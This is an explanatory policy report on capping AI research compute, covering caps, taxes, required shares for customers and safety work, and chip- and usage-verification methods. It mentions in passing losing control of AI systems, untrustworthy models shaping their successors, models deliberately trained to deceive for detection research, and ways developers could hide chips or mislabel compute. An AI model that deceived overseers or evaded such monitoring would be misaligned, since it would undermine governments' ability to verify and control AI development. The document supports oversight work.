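*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines three restrictions. Each company gets a yearly cap on its research compute. A progressive tax applies as the company approaches the cap, with a threshold high enough to spare small companies. A limit on single training runs serves as a backstop.

A limit on the size of a single training run is a backstop to the cap on research compute. If a government halved the example developer's research compute to 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year, the developer could still put it all into one run five times larger than its present final training run, unless a run limit prevented it. The run limit also makes cheating harder, because a developer can pass off scattered experiments as inference more easily than a giant training run.

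Whether to use a tax or a cap depends partly on how harm grows with research. If harm rises gradually with progress, as when jobs disappear faster than people can retrain, a tax makes developers pay for the harm and lets the most valuable research continue. If harm comes suddenly past some point, as it might if people lost control of an AI system, a cap is safer because it fixes the amount of research. The essay adds that a cap leaves the government less certain of the cost to industry, and that too tight a cap could do more economic damage than the government is willing to risk.

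With a tax, by contrast, a government sets the added cost but can't be sure how much research compute developers will use. Suppose an H100-hour of research compute costs a developer $3. If developers use 1% less for every 1% rise in cost, a tax of $3 an hour halves their research compute. If they use only 0.3% less for every 1% rise, the same tax reduces it by just 19%, and halving it would take a tax of about $27. A government could adjust the rate as it learned how developers responded, but that takes time, and research might advance quickly in the meantime.

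Developers will also pay more as AI becomes more valuable, so a fixed tax will gradually deter them less. This is partly an advantage, according to the essay, because it relieves pressure that would build up under a fixed cap. But it is mostly a drawback for a government worried about automated research, because developers would be most willing to pay the tax when their AI researchers were most productive. The essay also warns that the companies willing to pay most may be those doing the riskiest work.

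Letting developers trade compute allowances, as companies trade carbon allowances, would make this worse. A tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, but a FLOP of frontier research is more dangerous than a FLOP at a start-up. Start-ups would have good reason to sell their allowances to the leading laboratories.

The essay also proposes a higher cap for any company with an approved safety case, a documented argument that the company can manage faster progress. This would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety. But officials would have to decide which safety cases were good enough, and the essay says elsewhere that rules about this would probably not be easy for governments to write, because experts disagree about both the risks and how much protection is enough.

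### Minimum shares for customers and safety

AI Futures Project suggests requiring a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on external inference and at least 25% on safety research. The company would either publish that research or donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits. At most 5% would remain for capabilities research, including training. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to impose them now.

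The next table applies these figures to the example developer and treats all its present research as capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Today | Under the minimums |
|---|---|---|
| External inference | 50%, or 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year | 70%, or 8.7 × 10^27 |
| Published safety research | None | 25%, or 3.1 × 10^27 |
| Capabilities research | 50%, or 6.2 × 10^27 | 5%, or 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Capabilities research, with spillover from safety work | 50%, or 6.2 × 10^27 | 10%, or 1.2 × 10^27 |

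The 5% allowance equals what the developer now uses for final training alone, but it would also have to cover experiments and AI researchers. If the developer kept the current proportions among the three, final training would shrink to a tenth of its current size.

The last row reflects the group's assumption that safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute would. With the exponent of 0.7 used earlier, cutting the share of compute spent on capabilities research from 50% to 5% makes that research five times slower, while cutting it to an effective 10% makes it about three times slower. The assumption is a guess, and the size of the slowdown depends heavily on it. If half of the safety compute advanced capabilities, the effective share would be 17.5% and research would be only about twice as slow.

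AI Futures Project would rather adjust the shares based on auditors' measurements of AI capabilities than keep them constant. Constant shares would add most of the extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak, and the group thinks time is more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. Eventually, it would prefer a limit on the risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors. That would target the danger more directly, but the assessors would have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened.

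AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require pacing with little preparation. One reader of its post replied that no federal statute mentions how companies allocate compute, and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

### What counts as research

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests that its yearly cap should count as research any computing that the company controls or pays for, if the results benefit the company's research in some way.

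With minimum shares, a regulator only has to recognise external inference and published safety work, because everything else falls into the remaining 5%. Under the essay's test, an AI assistant that prepares the company's accounts wouldn't count as research, so a developer might be tempted to label a research project "finance". Under the minimum shares, that label makes no difference, because finance uses up the same 5%. The drawback is that harmless office work competes with research for a small amount of compute.

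A developer could pay an outside firm to generate synthetic training data. The firm would buy access to the developer's finished model, have it solve millions of practice problems, discard the wrong answers and sell the rest back to the developer. The developer's records would show the compute used for this as serving a customer rather than as research.

AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data. The essay's test would allow the purchase but count the computing towards the research budget, which is more flexible but requires the developer to find out how much computing its supplier used. A developer could also generate the data before a cap took effect, a danger AI Futures Project raises about a full pause. Aguirre's method would count that computing towards the new model no matter when it took place.

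**Customer logs.** A chatbot's conversations with customers are useful training material, and the developer gets them at no extra cost. If it trains on them, serving customers benefits its research, and a strict reading of the essay's test would count much of its external inference as research. AI Futures Project would instead forbid training on customer data or anything else the developer retains from external inference. This rule is much simpler, but unless it made an exception, it would stop developers from using real attacks to teach their models to refuse new kinds of misuse.

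**Internal AI assistants.** An AI system that writes code for a developer's experiments counts as doing research under either approach. The harder cases involve assistants that formally work for someone else. A developer could set up a separate company, sell it access to a model and let it run the experiments. The essay recognises that caps on companies encourage this kind of splitting, and says regulators would have to prevent it or count related companies as one. An independent customer might also use the model for AI research and publish results that help the developer, which no rule about the developer's own compute would prevent.

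AI Futures Project also considers letting companies use a model to help with research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. According to its modelling, this would slow progress less than the minimum shares at low levels of capability and more at high ones. It would also delay the point at which a capable but untrustworthy model could influence the design of its successor. A reader of AI Futures Project's post objected that it is hard to say when a model's training ends, since developers keep updating their models. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as helping with research.

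**Distillation.** When a small model learns from a large one, Aguirre adds the large model's training compute to the small one's total. Otherwise a developer could release a low-compute copy of a model that it wasn't allowed to train. A yearly research budget doesn't need this rule for the developer's own models, because the large model's training compute has already counted toward the budget.

The purpose of distillation can also be unclear. A developer may want a smaller model to serve customers more cheaply. Under the minimum shares, training that model would use some of the 5%, even though it might benefit only customers. A regulator could exempt this training, but the developer would learn how to make small models more capable, and could apply what it learned to its AI researchers.

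Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people so that they can test ways of detecting deception. This takes the same code and chips as other training, and a method that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more useful too. AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know much more about their own work than regulators do and most projects mix the two.

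To discourage companies from spending their safety compute on capabilities research, the proposal would make them publish their results and code by default. A company that did capabilities research with this compute would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Approved categories, such as code that reveals a model's design, would be exempt. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would make sure that any progress in capabilities became public. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it to about 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

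If the rules demanded too much openness, companies would keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments, and so would learn less about the systems they actually use. Publication also deters capabilities research by giving it to rivals, including foreign companies under no cap. Under an alternative from AI Futures Project, the research stays private, and auditors check that it concerns safety and estimate how much it would help the company's main models. This keeps the research from rivals, but auditors must then make the difficult judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

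### The accounting period

A tight yearly limit shortens a burst of research but doesn't prevent one. If the example developer may use a tenth of its yearly capacity for research, its limit is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. With every chip on research, it would reach that limit in a little over five weeks. If it kept serving its customers as usual and used only the half of the fleet that did research before, it could work at its old pace for about ten weeks and would then have to stop research until the next year.

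| Accounting period | Allowance (FLOP) | Time to spend it with the whole fleet | Time to spend it with half the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 × 10^27 | 37 days | 73 days |
| Quarter | 3.1 × 10^26 | 9 days | 18 days |
| Month | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3 days | 6 days |
| Week | 2.4 × 10^25 | 17 hours | 34 hours |

A developer could run two of these bursts back to back. If it saved one year's allowance for the last ten weeks and began using the next year's on 1 January, it could do research at full pace for almost five months. A regulator could prevent this by applying the limit to any 12 consecutive months, so that January's research would count against the same limit as December's.

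A developer would normally probably prefer to work steadily. With an exponent of 0.7, research at a constant tenth of the fleet achieves about 32% of a normal year's progress. Ten weeks at the old pace achieves about 20%, and five weeks with every chip achieves 16%, because doubling the compute doesn't double the speed. A developer might still choose the five-week burst if it were racing a competitor or believed it was a few weeks from a breakthrough. The second case most worries advocates of a cap.

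Shorter periods leave less room for this but make normal work awkward. Under a monthly limit, a developer couldn't put 30% of its chips on a training run for two months, even if it did no research for the rest of the year. It would have to run the same job on 10% of its chips for about six months. A developer that postponed research because of a fault or a lack of ideas would also lose part of its allowance, unless it could carry over what it hadn't used.

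The strictest option is to limit the rate, so that the developer could never have more than 100,000 of its million H100-equivalents on research at once. This prevents bursts, and a regulator could count the chips assigned to research instead of adding up FLOP. But the developer couldn't switch spare chips to research when customers use AI less, such as overnight.

A regulator could combine a loose limit on the rate with a tighter one on the total. Suppose research may use up to 20% of the fleet at any moment but must average no more than 10% over any 12 months. The developer could run a fairly large training job, but it could never do research at more than about half its speed before the cap, and it could keep up that pace for at most six months.

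The essay's cap applies to a whole year, so it allows the ten-week burst unless the essay's training-run limit or tax discourages it. AI Futures Project doesn't specify a period for its minimum shares. If companies measured them over a year, a developer could do all its capabilities research in a few weeks and make up the customers' share afterwards.

### Better service and small errors

Customers get much more compute under these caps than under a limit on chips. To halve research by cutting the example developer's fleet, a government might have to leave customers with an eighth of the compute they had before. Under AI Futures Project's minimums, they would get 40% more than before. The developer would probably have to lower its prices to sell it all. If sales rise by 2% for every 1% that the price falls, the price drops by about 15% and revenue rises by 18%. If sales rise by only 1% for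 every 1% that the price falls, the price drops by 29% and revenue stays the same.

In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, described pacing as this kind of reallocation. If some automated research turned out to be too dangerous, companies would move people and compute from it to serving customers, building new applications and making AI safer, so innovation as a whole would not have to slow down. The institute did not specify which research activities such a policy should cover, but suggested that this might depend on their speed or the capabilities they develop.

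That open question matters because small amounts of mislabeled compute have a larger effect under a tight cap. Suppose the example developer, under the 70% and 25% minimums, secretly does capabilities research on 7% of the compute it labels as customer compute. That is 5% of its fleet, so capabilities research doubles from 5% to 10% of the fleet and goes about 62% faster than the rules intend. Under Larsen and Dean's 15% limit, the same deception would raise research compute by a third and research speed by about 22%.

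A tighter limit still allows less research in absolute terms, so auditors' mistakes are no reason for a government to choose a loose one. But the government should expect a smaller slowdown than it planned. Leaving aside any spillover from safety work, a government that aimed to make research five times slower would make it only three times slower if auditors missed one chip in twenty.

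## How compliance could be checked

To enforce a cap on installed compute, inspectors have to find the chips and whoever controls them, while a cap on usage requires them to establish what the chips computed and for what purpose. Governments have some experience tracing chips, because export controls depend on it, but very little checking what chips do. An AI system doing research and a chatbot serving customers both run as inference, so even a perfect count of a chip's operations wouldn't show which one it was running.

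### Counting the chips

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an auditor could check sales records by following a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs. The records reveal little about a company's research. But companies can forge them, and chips often pass through distributors and small resellers on their way to a data centre, so Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low.

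According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

A chip registry would record the owner and location of every chip. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could build one with ordinary engineering. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so each chip's record could start at the factory. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

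Critics called this a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that American factories and pharmacies already follow similar rules for drugs such as Xanax. By its rough guess, Plan A would move the chip industry from about average regulation to the most heavily regulated 5% of US industries. This is a real burden, but it would fall on a few large companies.

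**Location checks** time a chip's reply to a server at a known place to work out how far away the chip could be. The server sends a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

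The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, and an operator can distort the timing. As remedies, Avellar and Grunewald propose registering each chip at a particular site and placing many servers near high-risk countries. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who controls it, because a bank and an AI developer may rent machines in the same building.

**Site visits** give stronger evidence, but inspectors have to enter the building. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, allegedly using dummy servers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that machines work, and suggest using running chips' secret keys to verify their identity. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake. The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have the money or technology for routine visits,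 so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors, though no such system exists yet.

These methods come from export enforcement, where the problem is usually that a chip has left its authorised location. Under a cap, inspectors have to look for chips that a developer has but never declared. One of Avellar and Grunewald's ideas could help with both. The government would pick chips at random from a registry and give the owners a day or two to send them in. If 5% of a cloud company's registered chips had gone to a developer, a request for 60 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. This wouldn't find chips that were never registered, so the registry would have to include chips made before the cap.

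**Power and cooling** limit how many chips a building can run, regardless of how many the developer reports. The example developer's million H100s need about 1.6 gigawatts. If its sites drew 2.4 gigawatts, an inspector would have good reason to look for another 500,000. Power companies already meter large sites, and cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, so collecting this evidence would reveal few of the developer's secrets. But it doesn't show whether the chips are being used for AI research or weather forecasting, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would lead to false alarms.

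### Finding out what the chips did

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* expects AI developers to track their own use just as carefully. Company job logs are therefore the easiest evidence to get, but also the easiest for a developer to mislabel. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check.

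Embedded auditors would work inside the company with about as much access as a trusted employee. AI Futures Project wants them to check that compute declared as external inference serves outside customers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogues 28 possible mechanisms, cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor can ask an engineer what an experiment is for, which no sensor can do. The drawback is that an outsider would see the company's most valuable secrets.

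METR already has employee-level access to some of Anthropic's systems, according to AI Futures Project. Auditors checking compute would need similar access, plus the usage records. AI systems could do some of the review, report only suspected violations and then have their memories wiped. But Scher points out that inspectors would have to be sure that the AI reviewer saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

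**Electrical measurements** reveal much less about a company's work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program fitted only to recordings of inference and idling flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

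These are good results for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate a million chips would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour. An operator could also contaminate the recordings that the program learns from, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. The program is designed to detect training, not AI systems doing research, which run as inference.

**Network monitoring** would check the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that turns this data into hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the content. The auditor would keep the hashes and later pick some at random. The operator would have to produce the matching data inside a protected facility, where computers would rerun the declared work to see whether the results agree. If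 an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it. They think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months, though rerunning AI work exactly is still difficult. The device would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but wouldn't directly stop the work. For a research cap, it might be most useful for measuring customer traffic, which has to leave the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers monitoring the links between servers, which would show more of the computation. Monitoring the links between a chip and its memory would show even more but would be very difficult.

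**On-chip counters** could measure FLOP without revealing the model or its data. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers their readings weak evidence if the chips' owner is dishonest. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Secure counters would measure total compute use for a usage cap, but they wouldn't show how much of it went to research.

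**Inference-only systems** would prevent some chips from training models. Training sends corrections backwards through a model's layers, while inference only passes data forwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes network equipment that would let data flow only from the chips holding early layers to those holding later ones. This would probably require custom hardware, and it's unclear how easily an operator could get around it.

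Chips that can't train a model can still run AI models that do research. Scher suggests letting chips run only approved models, or checking what users ask the models to do. The first option requires a reliable way to tell which models can do research, and the second has an automated system read customers' conversations.

| Method | What it shows | Cost in confidentiality | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
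| Sales records | Who bought the chips | Low | Yes, but they often miss resales |
| Chip registry | Each chip's owner and declared site | Low | No, but it needs no new science |
| Location checks | Roughly where a running chip is | Low | Basic prototype |
| Power and cooling data | Roughly how much hardware a site can run | Low | Yes, for large sites |
| Site visits | Which chips are present and working | High | Yes |
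| Company job logs | What the company says its chips did | Moderate | Yes, but outsiders rarely verify them |
| Embedded auditors | What the work was for | Very high | Similar access exists, but not for compute caps |
| Network monitoring | Whether declared work matches the traffic | Low, if the design works | Design only |
| On-chip counters | How many operations a chip did | Low | Only counters for debugging |
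| Inference-only systems | That the chips can't train models | Low, unless someone checks the content | No |

### Gaps in eight proposals

In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty and Aguirre's plan, for checking and enforcing international AI agreements. They divide the task into three parts: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared.

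Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include a method for finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on the other two problems.

Detection methods can be compared by how small a data centre can be before each method fails. Satellites are good at finding data centres above about 10 megawatts, estimated to be equivalent to 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size needs big cooling units that look out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

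Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, though it could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The load from 100 H100s looks like what millions of ordinary businesses each draw.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They warn that the lower figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Tracking new chips would make the search much easier, because inspectors would then have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

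They are more optimistic about chips already under monitoring, for which they consider existing proposals technically sufficient. But these proposals rely on being able to shut a site down if monitoring fails. A shutdown is acceptable under a temporary ban, but it defeats the purpose of a usage cap, which is meant to let customers keep using the chips.

### How ready is a "pause button"?

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above a set size. They argued that "credible mechanisms already exist", but acknowledged that some, especially changes to hardware, were not ready to use. Ansari's ratings from April 2026 support the claim for only part of their list:

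| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Export controls | Usable now |
| Controls on chip production | Partly usable now, otherwise near-term |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term |
| FLOP limits built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Licences that chips must renew to keep working | Needs research and development |
| Built-in limits on links between chips | Speculative |

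Ansari may be slightly too cautious about identity checks. Astral Codex Ten points out that US rules from January 2026 already require them for some chip exports, along with performance tests by outside laboratories. Still, governments can do a lot to control who gets chips, but they can't yet make a chip stop when a training run reaches a limit. Scher also concluded in June 2026 that methods for checking how chips are used need significant research.

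In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the 2025 paper is also one of the two proposals with no method for finding hidden chips, so its pause button would have no effect on chips that nobody knows about.

### Checking research by subtraction

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests a rough check on a developer's research compute. An inspector starts with all the compute the developer owns and subtracts what it uses for inference. For a cap that covers AI researchers, the inspector should subtract only inference for outside customers.

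The example developer's million H100-equivalents provide 8.76 billion chip-hours in a year. If meters and invoices show that customers used half of those, research used at most the other 4.38 billion. At 40% utilisation, that is 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP, though a safe upper estimate would assume the highest utilisation the developer could plausibly reach.

Actual research use may be lower, because the remainder also includes idle chips and office work. But under this check, if the developer reports only 3 billion chip-hours of research, it has to account for the other 1.38 billion.

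A dishonest developer could label research compute as customer use. If it overstated customer use by 10%, it could hide 438 million chip-hours, a tenth of its research compute. Auditors can reduce this risk by comparing the developer's records with customers' bills and by counting related companies as one.

The check also requires an accurate count of chips. Suppose the developer has 200,000 H100-equivalents that it never declared and uses them all for research. The inspector still calculates 4.38 billion chip-hours, but the true figure is 6.13 billion, or 40% more. If research may use only 10% of the declared million chips, the same hidden chips would triple the compute used for research.

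A government that caps the compute a developer uses still has to count the developer's chips to know how much computation the developer could have done. It also has to find out what the computation was for.

### Inside one country and between rivals

AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be enough to enforce limits inside the United States. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers and strong protections for them might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if penalties are harsh. This seems plausible for now, because a large developer has many employees who could notice a secret research programme, and the government can demand records and prosecute executives. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2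 billion since 2010.

Whistleblowers may become less useful as AI systems take over research. Scher expects that a secret project will eventually need chips but few human experts, so fewer people could report it. Closer monitoring of the remaining staff could help, but he warns that governments could use it for political repression.

Rival states can't rely on each other's auditors or courts, and a government might help its own developers cheat. AI Futures Project therefore thinks an international agreement would need stronger hardware checks, such as network monitoring and inference-only systems. It would also have to deal with "dark compute", or chips that aren't monitored under the agreement. If governments haven't prepared these tools, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips at first. Scher and colleagues similarly conclude that, under their draft treaty, chips would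 probably need inspectors on site at all times or have to stay off until remote monitoring is reliable.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best ways to find them. Inspecting declared sites isn't enough. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it focused on individual facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors demand short-notice access to any facility in a member country, and a similar rule would be useful for AI. But no country has used that power, perhaps because doing so amounts to a public accusation.

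A hidden site matters more under a stricter agreement. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has 1% of the example developer's capacity, so failing to find it would barely weaken a cap that halved the developer's fleet. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, which the same site could exceed in about three days.

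## How better chips and algorithms erode a fixed cap

A developer can obey a cap and still get more out of its allowance each year. If the law limits the number of chips, the developer can replace old chips with faster ones. If it limits FLOP, researchers can look for methods that need fewer of them. How quickly a fixed cap weakens depends on what its unit leaves out:

effective research compute after t years = research compute allowed at the start × h^t × a^t

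Here h is the yearly improvement in hardware that the cap's unit doesn't count, and a is yearly algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a developer reach a given capability with less computation. If a developer may use 10^26 FLOP and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, measured by the algorithms of the cap's first year.

### What better hardware adds

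A cap on the number of chips does not limit their speed. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed has risen by 36% a year. At that rate, a developer that always used the newest chips would have 2.5 times its original computing speed after three years. Few developers replace all their chips every year, but one that replaced a third of them each year would have 1.9 times its original speed after three years.

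The 16-bit trend also leaves out gains from using number formats with fewer than 16 bits. From the H100 to the Rubin, 16-bit speed rose by about 41% a year, while TPP rose by about 72% a year.

A cap in megawatts does not limit how much computing each watt provides. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of leading chips has doubled every two years. In the earlier comparison of two 100-megawatt sites, the gains from replacing H100s with Rubins equal 27% a year in 16-bit speed and 54% a year in TPP, so Epoch AI's 40% is a reasonable middle figure.

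Under a spending cap, a developer can buy more compute as chips get cheaper relative to their performance. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the TPP a dollar buys rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At rates within that interval, a fixed budget would buy 2.5 to 4.6 times as much TPP after three years.

TPP per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's generation of chips between the H100 and the Rubin. A regulator who set a spending cap in early 2024 based on the recent trend would have underestimated how much compute the cap would allow a year later.

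Caps in FLOP/s or research FLOP avoid this kind of erosion if the law fixes the numerical precision, so for them h is 1.

For a share limit, h is the growth of the developer's whole fleet, which grows much faster than individual chips improve. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

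Growth may be slowing. In a more recent analysis, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. If additions kept growing at the newer rate, total capacity would eventually grow at that rate too.

Suppose a share limit cuts the example developer's research from 50% of its compute to 5%. Research compute returns to its old level once the fleet has grown tenfold. That takes 23 months if the fleet grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, 20 months at a factor of 4, and 30 months at a factor of 2.5. The limit might slow the fleet's growth, since a developer that must use 95% of its chips for other things has less reason to buy more, unless customers want the extra compute.

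### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms erode every cap on compute, whatever its unit. Their rate of improvement is also much harder to measure than that of hardware.

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared. More recent estimates are mostly higher.

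Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The parameter k measures how much capability a model gains from extra training compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. Comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama gave an average k of 0.168. Models of one generation share a training recipe, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

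How quickly a fixed cap erodes depends heavily on k, and three generations of one company's models are weak evidence for its value. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of about 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20. The full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues used the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was 9.

In their results, the most capable models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, and better algorithms account for about 0.3 of those points. This suggests that if training compute were frozen but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, capability would still grow at more than half its recent pace.

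The highest estimates concern catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, identifies the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute over time and fits a line through them. It finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 or about 60 a year, depending on how one averages across levels. The author's best guess, which takes other evidence into account, is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

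A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the estimate. The author left them out and still got 16× per year by one method, and 44× instead of 60× by the other. The commenter accepted this but objected that developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, and that newer models use more compute when they answer, which the training figures leave out. Both would make the estimate too high.

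Catch-up progress matters a lot for a low limit on single training runs. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as MIRI's draft treaty allows for a new run. If the compute needed to match a model falls by a factor of 20 a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after about four months. If it falls by a factor of 3 a year, it would take a year.

Distillation is one reason developers catch up so fast. It doesn't help a developer go beyond the best existing model, so a rate of 20 or 60 would greatly overstate how fast a capped leader could advance.

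Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates. Its author, who worked on the 2024 and 2025 studies, guesses that the overall rate is a factor of about 10 a year, counting all stages of training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, later revision) |
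| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms | 9 | 3–40 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". For example, the 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given time, and one critic calculated that correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. But a simple comparison also points to fast progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies that algorithms improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. The calculations below use factors of 3 and 6 a year.

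### Three years under five caps

The next table shows the example developer over three years under five caps. Each cap initially cuts the developer's research compute tenfold, from 6.2 × 10^27 to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Under the first three, the developer keeps using half its fleet for research and always has the newest chips. Research compute before the cap is set to 1.

| Cap | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3 years, algorithms improving 3x a year | After 3 years, algorithms improving 6x a year |
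|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 6.8 | 54 |
| 160 megawatts | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 7.4 | 59 |
| 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 22 |
| 6.2 × 10^26 research FLOP a year | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 22 |
| 5% of compute for research | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 97 | 780 |
| No cap | 1 | 3.3 | 11 | 36 | 970 | 7,800 |

Over three years, algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of a fixed budget by 27 if it runs at threefold a year, and by 216 if it runs at sixfold. Better chips multiply it by a further factor of less than three. Even a perfect choice of unit for the cap would remove only the erosion from better chips, which is the smaller part.

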